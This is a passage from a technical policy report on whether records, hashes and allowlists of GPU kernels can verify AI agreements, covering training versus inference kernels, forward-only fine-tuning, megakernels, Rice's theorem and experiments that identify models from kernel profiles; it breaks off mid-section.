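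Not every server makes this distinction. vLLM (2026) describes a Triton attention kernel that its developers tested on prefill-heavy, decode-heavy and mixed loads. The difference is clearer in models with linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. According to *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026), existing systems run these models with the same chunked forward algorithm in training and prefill, but use a step-by-step one for decoding.

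### Communication between GPUs

An all-reduce adds up matching arrays from several GPUs and gives every GPU the result. When each GPU trains its own copy of a model on different data, an all-reduce sums their gradients so that all copies make the same update, as *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) describes. Inference needs the same operation when several GPUs split each layer between them. If two GPUs each hold half the rows of a weight matrix, each can compute only part of every sum in the output, and an all-reduce adds the two parts.

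*RPEG* assumes two all-reduces per layer in each forward pass for models split this way, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. A 32-layer model then needs 64 per forward pass, whether it is answering a question or training. Training needs 192 in total when the backward pass is included. The amount of data would be even more informative than the count. When a server decodes one token for each of 16 users at a width of 4,096, each all-reduce handles about 131 kilobytes, while the gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The kernel's name doesn't show the amount of data, but it can give a rough hint, because communication libraries choose different methods for small and large messages and some servers have special all-reduce kernels for small ones.

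Large training runs often save memory by having each GPU permanently store only a fraction of the weights. In the runs that Kurzynski and colleagues profiled, an all-gather assembled each layer's weights before the forward pass and again before the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then summed the gradients and gave each GPU its share. This pattern is typical of training, but the individual kernels also appear in inference. vLLM's attention code uses an all-gather to collect queries from several GPUs, and its standard routine for merging their results uses both an all-gather and a reduce-scatter.

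DeepSeek's communication library shows that a software update can eliminate a distinctive kernel. The library's dispatch kernels send tokens to their experts, and its combine kernels return the results. The first version of *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had one set of kernels for training and prefill and a separate low-latency set for decoding. The second version has a single interface for all three. The backward pass needs no new operation, because the backward pass of a dispatch is a combine and vice versa. The library compiles its kernels while the program runs, so different settings may still produce different binaries, but an inspector can no longer rely on separate sets of kernels to distinguish decoding from training and prefill.

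### Building an optimizer from ordinary kernels

Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. For a gradient g, it computes:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages, η sets the step size, and ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. PyTorch has a fused version that does all of this in one kernel, with "FusedAdam" in its name, which no ordinary inference program would run. But the formulas contain only addition, multiplication, division and square roots, and PyTorch can also compute them one operation at a time with generic kernels. Inference uses the same kind of kernels to add biases or rescale numbers.

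Avoiding the fused kernel slows the update because each generic kernel has to read its inputs from memory and write its results back. *RPEG* counts 28 bytes of memory traffic per parameter for an efficient Adam update, or about 224 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model. An H100 can move that much data in roughly 70 milliseconds. Generic kernels might take several times as long, but the whole run would slow down much less because the update normally takes up so little of a training step.

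Other optimizers use different kernels. *PyLO* (2025) describes a learned optimizer, in which a small neural network computes the updates. The optimizer's profile includes two dedicated kernels alongside general matrix multiplications, sums and element-by-element operations. Much of the computation in Muon, which several developers of large models have adopted, is matrix multiplication. A list of known optimizer kernels would therefore catch only developers who use standard fused code.

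### Training that includes inference

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that modern systems separate generating answers from updating the model. An ordinary inference server often generates the answers.

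Jiang timed this process for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on eight H100s. An average step took 1,225 seconds, including 591 for generation and 499 for training. The proportions vary a good deal. In PyTorch's tuned example, generation took 5.4 seconds and training took 17.1. If both stages share the same GPUs, the record contains both decoding and backward-pass kernels. If the developer puts generation on separate GPUs, those GPUs run the kernels of a chatbot server, even though they are doing much of the work of a training run.

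This kind of training also gives developers a reason to use identical kernels in both stages. Because computers round off each calculation, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A trainer and a server with different kernels can assign different probabilities to the same token, which can make learning unstable. To prevent this, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams checked every kernel in the forward pass of Qwen3 1.7B and imported vLLM's forward operations into the trainer. They wrote the missing backward steps in plain PyTorch. The vLLM team reported that the run was 2.4 times slower than one with mismatched kernels but reached a higher reward in fewer steps.

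Later versions reduced the slowdown. Jiang's system slowed the whole process by 25%, and its configuration lists the same implementation of one group of operations for the trainer's forward pass, prefill and decoding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes custom matrix-multiplication kernels that run in both vLLM and a training framework. These developers removed many of the differences between training and inference kernels because the differences were making their models worse, not because they were trying to hide anything.

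### Training without a backward pass

A few training methods use forward passes only, so the kernels of the backward pass never appear. One is MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues at Princeton published in 2023 for fine-tuning language models. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction z, with one number for every weight.
2. Add a small multiple εz to the weights, run the forward pass and note the loss, L₊.
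3. Subtract 2εz, run the forward pass again and note the new loss, L₋.
4. Restore the weights, then move them by −η · z · (L₊ − L₋) / 2ε.

The fraction in the last step estimates how steeply the loss rises in the direction z, and the minus sign moves the weights toward lower loss. The program saves memory by regenerating z from the same random seed each time instead of storing it. Besides the forward pass, it needs only random numbers and simple arithmetic, which a chatbot server also uses, for instance to sample the next token from the model's probabilities. It needs about as much memory as inference. Malladi and colleagues could fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on one 80-gigabyte A100, while ordinary training with Adam could fit only a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

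The method learns slowly because two forward passes measure the slope in only one direction, while a backward pass gives the slope for every weight. It still came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model. Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, also score randomly altered copies of a model and adjust the model towards the better ones. Published work on large language models has mostly used these methods for fine-tuning, so they are a more realistic way around a rule on fine-tuning than around a limit on the largest training runs. Even a complete list of backward and optimizer kernels would therefore not catch every case of fine-tuning.

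### Weather, proteins, recommendations and simulations

Many kernels that language models use also run in work that few AI treaties would be meant to restrict. In an article on CUTLASS, NVIDIA describes matrix multiplication as crucial both to deep learning and to GPU computing more widely. Whether an inspector can recognise a particular application depends on how far its developers have moved away from the common design.

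A traditional weather simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates their temperature, pressure and wind, using kernels that look little like a neural network's. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now also runs AIFS, an AI forecasting system built around a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. AIFS's published code can use FlashAttention, so its attention kernels can have the same names as a language model's.

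Meta's protein model ESM-2 treats amino acids as a language model treats words. Its largest version is a transformer with 15 billion parameters, and it has no distinctive kernel that would mark it as a protein model. Models in the AlphaFold family, which predict a protein's shape, also use "triangle" operations that compare three parts of the molecule at a time. NVIDIA supplies special kernels for these operations, so a triangle kernel is a good sign of work on molecular structure.

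Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or advertisement, often spend much of their time looking up rows in very large tables of users and products. These lookups use special kernels, so an inspector could reasonably take a record full of them as evidence of a recommender. The rest of the model usually consists of linear layers, which run on standard matrix-multiplication kernels. Some newer recommenders also apply attention to each user's history.

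Scientific programs can even use the low-precision multiplications that chipmakers designed for AI. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, but recent AI chips are much faster with 8-bit and 16-bit ones. The Ozaki scheme uses this faster arithmetic by splitting each 64-bit matrix into several slices of small integers. The program multiplies pairs of slices exactly, then scales and adds the results. A common version drops the least significant pairs, which leaves s(s + 1)/2 multiplications for s slices per matrix, or 28 for seven slices. If the program calls the library's normal 8-bit kernel for each pair, the record can contain the same matrix-multiplication kernel that a language model with 8-bit weights uses. NVIDIA has also built this kind of emulation into cuBLAS, where a dedicated kernel may be easier to recognise.

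These examples matter for agreements that restrict some AI work and permit the rest, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which makes exceptions for narrow applications. A triangle kernel or a table lookup can support a developer's account of what a chip is doing. But a dishonest developer could run a few such kernels alongside a language model, and a weather forecaster may have no distinctive kernels to support a true account.

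### Purpose

Suppose two organisations fine-tune the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same type of chip, one on hospital letters and the other on reports from a drone unit. Both programs turn the text into tokens, each a whole number, and pack them into sequences of 8,192. The first layer uses each number to look up a row of weights, and from then on both runs work with matrices of the same sizes. If the settings and software match, the two runs launch the same kernels in the same order, the same number of times and with the same dimensions, even though the data and the final weights differ.

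Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because the text affects which expert each token goes to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from this routing. A log of how many tokens each expert received would reveal much less than a log of every token's route, but it could still differ between the two organisations. A list of which kernels ran would not differ, since the same grouped multiplication kernel can handle any distribution of tokens.

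American export rules depend on this missing information. The restricted AI chips fall under export classifications 3A090 and 4A090, as Ansari notes, but other sections of the Export Administration Regulations cover how a buyer will use a product. Section 744.21 requires a licence to export covered items to China and several other countries if the exporter has "knowledge" that the buyer intends the item "entirely or in part" for a "military end use". Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability". Military end use means incorporating an item into listed military equipment, or using an item that "supports or contributes to" activities such as operating, maintaining, developing or producing that equipment. Separate sections apply to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons.

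In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied this approach to AI training in a policy statement. It warned that exporters may need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data-center operator will use them to train a model for a company based in China or certain other countries, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. To apply the rule, an official has to find out who the customer is, what the model is for and what the exporter knew. The drone unit and the hospital have matching kernel records, but the rule might well cover the drone unit's project and would not cover the hospital's.

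Even the training data may not show what a model will be used for. A model that translates Russian could help refugees or an intelligence agency, and its owner could choose which after training. Contracts, customer records and the people involved are more likely to reveal what the owner intends. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for verifying a wide range of claims, including those about how a developer builds its models.

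## What hashes and allowlists of kernels could establish

A chip, or software guarding it, could hash each kernel before running it, as a measured boot does with firmware, and compare the result with a list. Depending on the design, this could support claims of quite different strength:

- A particular binary ran on the chip.
- Only binaries on a given list ran on it.
- The computation had some property, such as being inference or staying below a size limit.

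A trustworthy hash is enough to show that a particular binary ran. Showing that nothing else ran requires enforcing the allowlist at every launch and on every route by which code can reach the chip. The laws and draft agreements described earlier depend on properties of the computation, which neither a hash nor an allowlist can establish without further information about the binaries and their inputs.

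### What a matching hash proves

Finding two different files with the same hash should be infeasible, so a kernel whose hash matches that of a known binary contains the same code. The inspector still has to trust the component that computed the hash. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a study of hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) list the kernels sent to a chip as possible evidence, but only if the inspector trusts the chip to execute them.

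A kernel with the right code can still go wrong while it is running, for example if an attacker uses a memory error to change its execution path. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect this by comparing hardware counters from each run with those from a trusted run of the same kernel. Under controlled conditions, it detected up to 100% of the attacks tested. The monitor needs the input size and grid size to choose the right trusted run, because an intact kernel behaves differently on different inputs. A successful check shows that the kernel ran as its programmer intended, but not what the chip's owner was using it for.

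Enforcing an allowlist looks feasible. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets programs that don't trust each other share an AMD GPU. A security monitor examines each kernel when a program loads it, refuses to launch any that have not passed, and keeps approved code where kernels can't overwrite it. A similar monitor could compare each kernel's hash with an allowlist. With Honeycomb, launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13, but fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, was no slower. The prototype did not yet have hardware protection for the virtual machine that guards the GPU.

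The monitor would have to cover every way of sending code to the chip. *Numbat* (2026) describes a self-contained machine-learning framework that includes kernels that reach the GPU through Vulkan, a graphics interface that comes with the display driver. A monitor that covered only NVIDIA's CUDA software would miss these kernels.

### One operation, many hashes

Changing one byte of a binary produces an unrelated hash. A hash that isn't on the allowlist therefore doesn't show what the code does, or even whether it resembles code on the list. It could belong to a new training kernel or to an old addition kernel rebuilt with a newer compiler.

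Ordinary software development often produces unfamiliar hashes. NVIDIA's *Reducing CUDA Binary Size to Distribute cuML on PyPI*, about a data analysis library, explains that the compiler makes a separate version of a kernel for every combination of compile-time options and chip architecture. A kernel with three number formats, four tile sizes and five supported architectures would have 60 versions, and a new compiler release could change all of their hashes.

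The libraries that AI developers use contain a lot of such code. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) found that GPU code makes up 68% to 91% of each of PyTorch's four largest libraries. NVIDIA doesn't publish how these files store GPU code, so Zhang and Ali-Eldin had to work out the structure before they could locate individual kernels.

Two chips with the same library file may still run different kernels. In the NVIDIA forum post *cuBLAS batched FP32 SGEMM dispatcher picks suboptimal kernel on RTX 5090 (sm_120)*, a user reports that the same cuBLAS file switched to larger tiles for larger matrices on an RTX PRO 6000 but not on an RTX 5090, although both chips have the same architecture number. An inspector comparing their records might suspect different workloads even if only the card differed.

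Just-in-time compilation makes it even harder to prepare a list in advance. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) describes a Triton kernel whose programmer had mistakenly marked values that change as compile-time constants, so the same source code produced a new binary for each new value until the mistake was fixed. *Numbat* generates code at run time by design, compiling whatever chain of element-by-element operations a program uses.

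A vendor could ease the problem by signing every kernel in its libraries, so that the chip would check one signature instead of consulting a list of hashes. That would work well for cuBLAS, since NVIDIA knows which kernels it ships. It would not help with custom kernels, which developers write for themselves and AI systems now write in large numbers.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which more than a thousand AI agents wrote kernels at once. The researchers tested it on 235 problems that NVIDIA had drawn from 124 real models, including forward and backward passes. By November 2026, the benchmark's website had accepted a kernel from the agents as correct for every problem. On the 209 problems with public rankings, the agents' kernels were on average 4.4 times faster than NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch baseline. Each finished kernel had many predecessors.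 For example, the best kernel for one attention problem came at the end of a chain of 270 steps. For another problem, the agents' program compiled between 41 and 71 source files of variants.

The median kernel was about 7,000 lines long, and Qu and colleagues say a person can't audit that much code as fast as the agents write it. Testing is quicker but can miss faults. An early kernel for the backward pass of attention passed all the official tests, then failed on other matrix shapes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the sums. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could help review kernel logs, and AI reviewers might well keep up with AI programmers. But even a perfect review of a general-purpose kernel would not show what model it was being used to train.

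### A short list is enough for any network

A very short list of approved kernels could still allow almost any neural network. The table shows how to build the main parts of a language model from ordinary kernels.

| Part of the model | Kernels that can compute it |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, forward and backward | Matrix multiplication |
| Softmax | Row maximum, subtraction, exponential, row sum, division |
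| Normalisation | Row sum, subtraction, multiplication, square root, division |
| Attention | Matrix multiplication, softmax, matrix multiplication |
| Looking up a token's weights | Multiplication by a matrix of zeros and ones |
| Adam update | Addition, multiplication, square root, division |

The host sets the order in which kernels run and how many times each one runs, so the same allowlist works for a model with any number of layers. The allowlist also permits training, because the backward pass consists of the same kinds of operation.

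Real programs already consist largely of such kernels. Mai and colleagues grouped the kernels in an image classifier, a language model running inference and GPT-2 in training into element-by-element operations, matrix operations and a few special cases such as sorting. Many were generic library functions that take the shape of the data as an argument.

### Kernels that read their instructions as data

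A single allowlisted kernel can replace the whole sequence of kernels if it reads its instructions from memory. Engineers developed this design to make chatbots faster. When a model generates one token at a time, each kernel has so little work that the GPU is idle much of the time between kernels. A "megakernel" avoids these gaps by starting once and running for the entire forward pass.

Spector, Singhal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to attention in *ThunderMLA*. Their kernel receives its instructions through an array, which they say can "dramatically modify its behavior". Two months later, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a complete language model in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*. Existing software split the forward pass into about a hundred kernels, while theirs ran it in one, with seven types of instruction.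 In *We Bought the Whole GPU, So We're Damn Well Going to Use the Whole GPU* (2025), the same Stanford group, Hazy Research, adapted the design to servers that handle many requests.

The Canadian company Cohere has since built a full server this way. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) explains how a 30-billion-parameter model produces each token:

1. The host divides the forward pass into small tasks, each typically one tile of one operation.
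2. It writes each task into GPU memory as 32 whole numbers. The first is a code for the type of operation, and the others give details such as the layer, the tile and which earlier results to wait for.
3. The host launches the megakernel, with one thread block on each of the H100's 132 processors.
4. Each block reads its next task, and the code at the start selects one of 16 operations.
5. The block waits until a counter in memory shows that its inputs are ready, does the work and raises another counter.
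6. When the tasks run out, the kernel ends.

For one user, the server produced 292 tokens per second, compared with 185 for vLLM. A log of kernel identities would show the same megakernel once per token. The information once spread over many kernel names is now in the task list, which the chip treats as data.

Identifying Cohere's kernel would still help an inspector who has the source code. Its 16 operations cover choosing experts, attention and the other steps of decoding, and none is specific to a backward pass, so the hash would be good evidence that a mixture-of-experts model was generating text. The hash is informative because the instruction set is narrow. If a megakernel's instructions were the general operations in the table above, it could run inference, training or a physics simulation, and its hash would not show which. The published engines all run inference, but Spector and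 colleagues expect the approach to speed up a much wider range of AI work.

One interpreter can already work for several models. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) uses a fixed interpreter for each chip architecture and a compiler that generates the task list from a model. This worked for all ten supported Llama-type models tested, and the task lists for the real models among them had up to 3,410 tasks. The compiler in *MPK* (2025) instead generates new GPU code for each task in the program it is compiling. Its megakernels may therefore differ from model to model, which would make a known hash more informative but would also leave the inspector with more unknown hashes.

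### What Rice's theorem rules out

Inspectors might learn more by analysing the code itself than by hashing it, but Rice's theorem appears to limit what such analysis can establish. Under this theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

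The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Suppose an algorithm could detect the property, and that a program that never finishes on any input lacks it. Let R be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program P finishes, we can write a program Q that runs P first and then does whatever R would do with its input. If P finishes, Q behaves exactly like R and has the property. If P runs for ever, Q never finishes on any input and lacks the property. Applying the algorithm to Q would therefore show whether P finishes. Since P can be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If programs that never finish do have the property, the same argument works with an R that lacks it.

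The theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, and a checker can refuse any program it can't decide or accept only code in a restricted form that is easier to analyse. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much the theorem matters for work on AI chips. They point out that a log of the operations a program carried out avoids the problem, because nobody has to predict which path the program would take.

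Honeycomb shows that a validator can prove that a real kernel can't touch memory belonging to other programs. In one of the paper's examples, a kernel fills an array using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes four bytes at a position that depends on its number, so the last of the 32,768 threads writes at an offset of 131,068 bytes from the start of the array. The validator works this out from the binary. At launch, the security monitor only has to check that the array starts far enough from the end of the permitted region.

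Most AI kernels have similarly regular patterns. Mai and colleagues validated all 149 kernels in their tests, and validating the roughly 70 used to train GPT-2 took 162 milliseconds in total. When a kernel used one array to look up positions in another, the validator couldn't determine the address, so the programmers had to add a check that ran with the kernel. GPT-2 training needed 44 of these checks for about 7,200 memory instructions.

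The method may be harder to apply to the newest chips. Qu and colleagues relied on testing because the formal tools they examined could not model some of the operations that make NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fast. Better formal tools could model these operations.

Better tools would still not establish a model's size or purpose. Honeycomb attaches about 30 conditions to each matrix-multiplication kernel, including conditions on the matrix shapes, and its monitor checks them against the actual arguments at every launch. Its evaluation measured multiplications from 2 × 2 up to 8,192 × 8,192. BERT inference and GPT-2 training both passed validation because both stay within the limits on memory. Even a proof that a kernel multiplies matrices of every size correctly would not reveal the model's size, because that kernel would suit a model of any size.

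To prove anything about a model's size, a checker needs the inputs as well as the code. Jaber and Jaber come close to this with a program that examines the task list before the megakernel starts. It rejects lists in which tasks could wait for each other forever or read results too early. In a test with 7,160 artificial lists, it accepted none of the 6,091 unsafe ones. The system also records the shapes of the arrays that the lists refer to, so an inspector who trusted these records could work out the sizes of the weight matrices.

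### The best case for an allowlist

Allowlists look most useful when a data center does one predictable job. For example, a company might declare that it will serve a certain model on H100s with a fixed version of its software. Zhang and Ali-Eldin built a tool that could produce the list for that job. It intercepts a function that the host calls once for each kernel before using it, and records the kernel's name. A second part of the tool finds the pieces of the library that contain those kernels and removes the rest. Across ten workloads and four frameworks, including PyTorch and vLLM, they found that about 75% of the GPU code was unnecessary for the job.

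An inspector could then treat any kernel outside the smaller set as a reason to ask questions. This would catch a careless change of use. It would also catch a switch to a model of a different width if the software writes matrix sizes into its kernels. However, a test run finds only the kernels that its own requests need. According to NVIDIA, cuBLAS chooses a kernel for each multiplication using a recommender system trained on timing data, so an unusually long prompt could call for a kernel that never appeared in the test. The operator would have to test many kinds of request and repeat the process after every software update. Even then, the list would identify the software but not the model, because a fine-tuned copy with different weights would run on the same kernels, and a version with more layers could too.

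An allowlist could also keep out undeclared code in general. A developer would have to submit a new kernel before using it, which would stop malicious programs and let reviewers examine unusual designs. This seems a modest burden for a server that changes twice a year, but it would be severe for a research group because agents now write so many kernels and compilers generate so much code on the fly. Approving the compiler instead of each binary would remove most of the delay, but it would also allow anything the compiler could produce, and Triton can express most of the computations in a neural network.

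Petrie and Aarne discuss a framework-based approach, similar to an allowlist, that avoids some of these problems. Developers can reach the chip only through a limited set of approved functions. The framework can leave out functions that a rule forbids. It can also require developers to declare a model's dimensions before they start, which makes a size limit trivial to check. The approach works because the framework, unlike a list of kernel hashes, controls the arguments as well as the code. Developers would have to adapt their work to the framework, and one based on existing software such as PyTorch could inherit security flaws.

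Under a treaty that permits inference but restricts training, the most attractive option is to leave training kernels off the allowlist. The chip would then block the backward kernel for attention, fused optimizers, and multiplication kernels that include a backward step. It would also be sensible to allow only megakernels with a narrow set of instructions for inference, not general-purpose ones. Standard training software would no longer run unchanged, and anyone who wanted to train would need new code that used the chip less efficiently.

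Training would still be possible using only the matrix multiplication and simple arithmetic that a server needs anyway. Cohere's narrow kernel doesn't change this, because it only handles decoding, and servers normally read prompts with the same kinds of large multiplication that training uses. The extra memory for attention wouldn't reliably prevent training either, because it grows with the square of the sequence length. The 4.3 gigabytes per layer calculated earlier for 8,192 tokens falls to about 67 megabytes for 1,024.

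The value of such a list therefore depends on how much it slows training down, and no one seems to have published a measurement of this for a large model. With a tenfold slowdown, a developer who needed 1,000 chips for a training run would need about 10,000 to finish in the same time, which would be expensive and hard to hide. A determined developer might accept a twofold slowdown. Fine-tuning takes so much less computation that even a tenfold slowdown might not prevent it.

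## Experiments that identify a known model from kernel names, counts and timings

Security researchers have used records of which kernels ran, how often, and for how long, to work out which neural network a GPU was running. In the most successful experiment, they picked the right model out of 60 every time. This is the strongest evidence against the view that kernel records reveal little, but most of the accuracy came from counts and running times, which checking kernels against a list does not use.

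### Ninety models, seven classifiers

Anwar and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could discover the design of a neural network by profiling a GPU. Their attacker can run and profile a program that contains the model, but can't see the model's code or weights. Companies often build products by fine-tuning a public model, so the attacker only has to work out which public model the company started from.

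The researchers' list had 90 entries, 60 of them in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow, a framework from Google. By their count, 24 models appear in both, which leaves 66 different designs. Most are image classifiers. Ten entries are text models, including RoBERTa, BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run a model ten times on an input of zeros, one input at a time, and save an aggregate profile, which leaves out the order of the kernels.
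2. Do this 20 times for every model on each of two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000.
3. Turn each profile into a row of numbers: the counts and times for each kernel, similar figures for the host's calls to the CUDA software, and the chip's clock speed, temperature and power.
4. Train a classifier on three quarters of the profiles and test it on the rest.

They tried seven standard classifiers on the 60 PyTorch models. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the right model for every test profile. Five others were right at least 96% of the time, but AdaBoost was right only 42% of the time. The earlier attacks they compare with theirs chose among at most 20 models.

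Every model in the test also appeared in the training data, and repeated runs of a model often gave identical profiles. A test profile could therefore be almost a copy of one in the training data. The perfect score shows that the 60 models have distinguishable profiles on one chip with one version of the software. It is much weaker evidence about models that were not in the training data.

### What identity contributes

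The researchers also trained each classifier on separate parts of the profile. The table shows the share of test profiles each classifier then identified. The table leaves out AdaBoost, which did badly with every part.

| Part of the profile | Random forest | Five other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 96–99.7% |
| GPU kernels, with counts and times | 100% | 98.5–99.9% |
| Host calls, with counts and times | 100% | 66–99.6% |
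| Clock speed, temperature, power and similar readings | 61% | 32–59% |
| Presence or absence only | 52% | 52–57% |

The last row is probably the closest published measurement of how well kernel identity alone can identify a known model. It uses 68 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a certain kernel or other event, such as a memory copy, occurred. The score of 52% to 57% is about 30 times the 1.7% expected from guessing at random among 60 models, so kernel identity does carry information about which known model ran.

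The training scores suggest why accuracy stopped there. The random forest fitted its training data perfectly with every other part of the profile, but got only 57% of the training profiles right with presence alone. A random forest can usually memorise its training data if the rows differ, so some models must have had identical entries, which even a better classifier could not separate. If each model had the same entries in all its profiles, a classifier could get only one model right in each matching group, and 57% would mean about 34 distinct patterns among the 60 models.

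Knowing which kernels ran would probably be less useful for telling language models apart than for image models. Image models use a wide variety of kernels, because cuDNN can compute a convolution in several ways and chooses among them partly by filter size. GoogLeNet and InceptionV3 are closely related, yet Anwar and colleagues found that GoogLeNet spent 32% of its GPU time in a kernel for one of these methods, while InceptionV3 spent 39% in kernels for another. Language models do most of their work in fewer kernels. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that the top five accounted for over 90% of the time spent reading a prompt and over 85% of the time spent writing an answer. All five performed matrix multiplication, attention or element-by-element operations.

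On the other hand, a kernel's identity would be more informative if the software wrote matrix sizes into its kernels, as DeepGEMM can. No one seems to have repeated the presence-only test on a large set of language models, so its value for them is uncertain.

### Why three numbers were enough

When the researchers ranked the kernel features by usefulness, durations took the first three places:

- the total time spent in `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, a matrix-multiplication kernel
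- the average time per run of the same kernel
- the total time spent in a kernel called `splitKreduce`

With these three numbers alone, four of the seven classifiers were right nearly 100% of the time.

The first two also reveal the number of runs, because total time is the average time multiplied by that number. For RoBERTa, dividing the kernel's total of 169.89 milliseconds by its average gives the 720 runs mentioned earlier. The fourth most useful feature was the number of times an element-by-element kernel ran.

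The classifier still needs kernel names to match each duration to a kernel. But the random forest also reached 100% using only the host's calls, which don't include the names of GPU kernels. The host uses the same call to launch any kernel, and it made that call 2,370 times for ten runs of GoogLeNet and 3,250 times for ten runs of RoBERTa. A record of how often the host launches kernels and how long its calls take can therefore identify a known model without kernel names.

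### One kernel, several matrix sizes

Anwar and colleagues link each combination of layer type and size to a specific kernel, but RoBERTa's layers share a single kernel. The model's dimensions suggest that this kernel handles matrices of different sizes.

The version of RoBERTa they describe has about 355 million parameters, which corresponds to a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. PyTorch normally carries out four large multiplications by weights in each layer:

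| Step in the layer | Weight matrix |
|---|---|
| Preparing the inputs to attention | 1,024 × 3,072 |
| Processing the output of attention | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| First half of the feed-forward block | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Second half of the feed-forward block | 4,096 × 1,024 |

That makes 96 multiplications per inference. The profile shows 72 runs per inference of the kernel above, which has tiles of 128 × 64, and 24 runs of a similar kernel with tiles of 128 × 128. The two counts also add up to 96, so three of the four multiplications in every layer appear to share a kernel. Any three of these matrices include at least two different sizes, so the shared kernel's running time should vary. It ranged from 81 to about 440 microseconds, although changes in clock speed probably account for some of that range.

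The counts reveal more than the names. If a model had the same width but only 12 layers, and the library made the same choices, the two kernels would run 36 and 12 times per inference instead of 72 and 24. An inspector could see the difference in depth, provided they knew how many inferences the record covered, which was always ten in this experiment.

Engineers with full access to a program don't rely on kernel names for matrix sizes either. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an AI agent makes kernels faster, sorts kernels into nine types of operation by matching patterns in their names, but gets the shapes from PyTorch's profiler. *VortexSynth* (2026) describes a way to rebuild a program's kernels as benchmarks for chip designers. The method uses a kernel's name to tell whether it runs on tensor cores, but takes the matrix shapes from the PyTorch call and the grid from the profiler.

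### Changing the chip or the framework

Accuracy fell sharply when the training and test profiles came from different GPUs, even though both chips belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation. The best classifier, naive Bayes, identified 71% of models when Anwar and colleagues trained it on the Quadro and tested it on the Tesla, and 75% when they did the reverse. The random forest identified 43% and 45%. Naive Bayes still placed about 96% of the models in the right family, such as ResNet or VGG, which means many of its mistakes were between models in the same family.

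Changing the framework had a larger effect. For the 24 image models in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, the best score was 58% after training on PyTorch profiles and 64% after training on TensorFlow profiles. Guessing would have given about 4%. The two frameworks use mostly different kernels, so much of what a classifier learned from one was missing in the other. When the training data included both frameworks, the random forest and naive Bayes identified every model.

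An inspector who knows the operator's chip and software could therefore avoid most of this loss by making reference profiles on the same setup. Five of the seven classifiers did as well with one profile per model as with all 20, and each profile took between 45 seconds and two minutes to make. Keeping the collection current would take more work, because library updates can replace the kernels a model uses.

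The researchers also tested altered models. They replaced the final layer of 56 image-recognition models, so that each chose among 10 categories instead of 1,000, and retrained them. Three classifiers using only the three best features still identified every design. Two classifiers with 25 features also identified every design after the researchers pruned the models by removing half of each one's weights. The pruning result is less impressive because this kind of pruning sets individual weights to zero and normally leaves the matrices the same size, so the GPU does the same calculations. Both results mean that an inspector can use a profile to identify the design a developer started from, but can learn little from it about what the developer retrained the model to do.

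### Rebuilding a network from its kernels

An older attack could describe networks that were not on any list. Hu, Liang and colleagues presented it in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) and later called it DeepSniffer. The attacker has physical access to a device and attaches probes to the connections between the CPU, the GPU and the GPU's memory. The probes show when each kernel starts and ends and which memory addresses it reads and writes, but not the kernel's name or the data being read and written. The researchers simulated the probes with NVIDIA's profiler on a K40, a much older data-center GPU.

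One convolution layer can become more than ten kernels, and a typical network launches between 65 and 1,500. Kernels from different types of layer can also look very similar. When the researchers classified each kernel separately, they got about 30% wrong. They improved on this by borrowing a method from speech recognition, where the rest of a sentence helps to identify an unclear word. Network designers also follow habits. For example, they often put normalisation after a convolution, followed by ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The full method works as follows:

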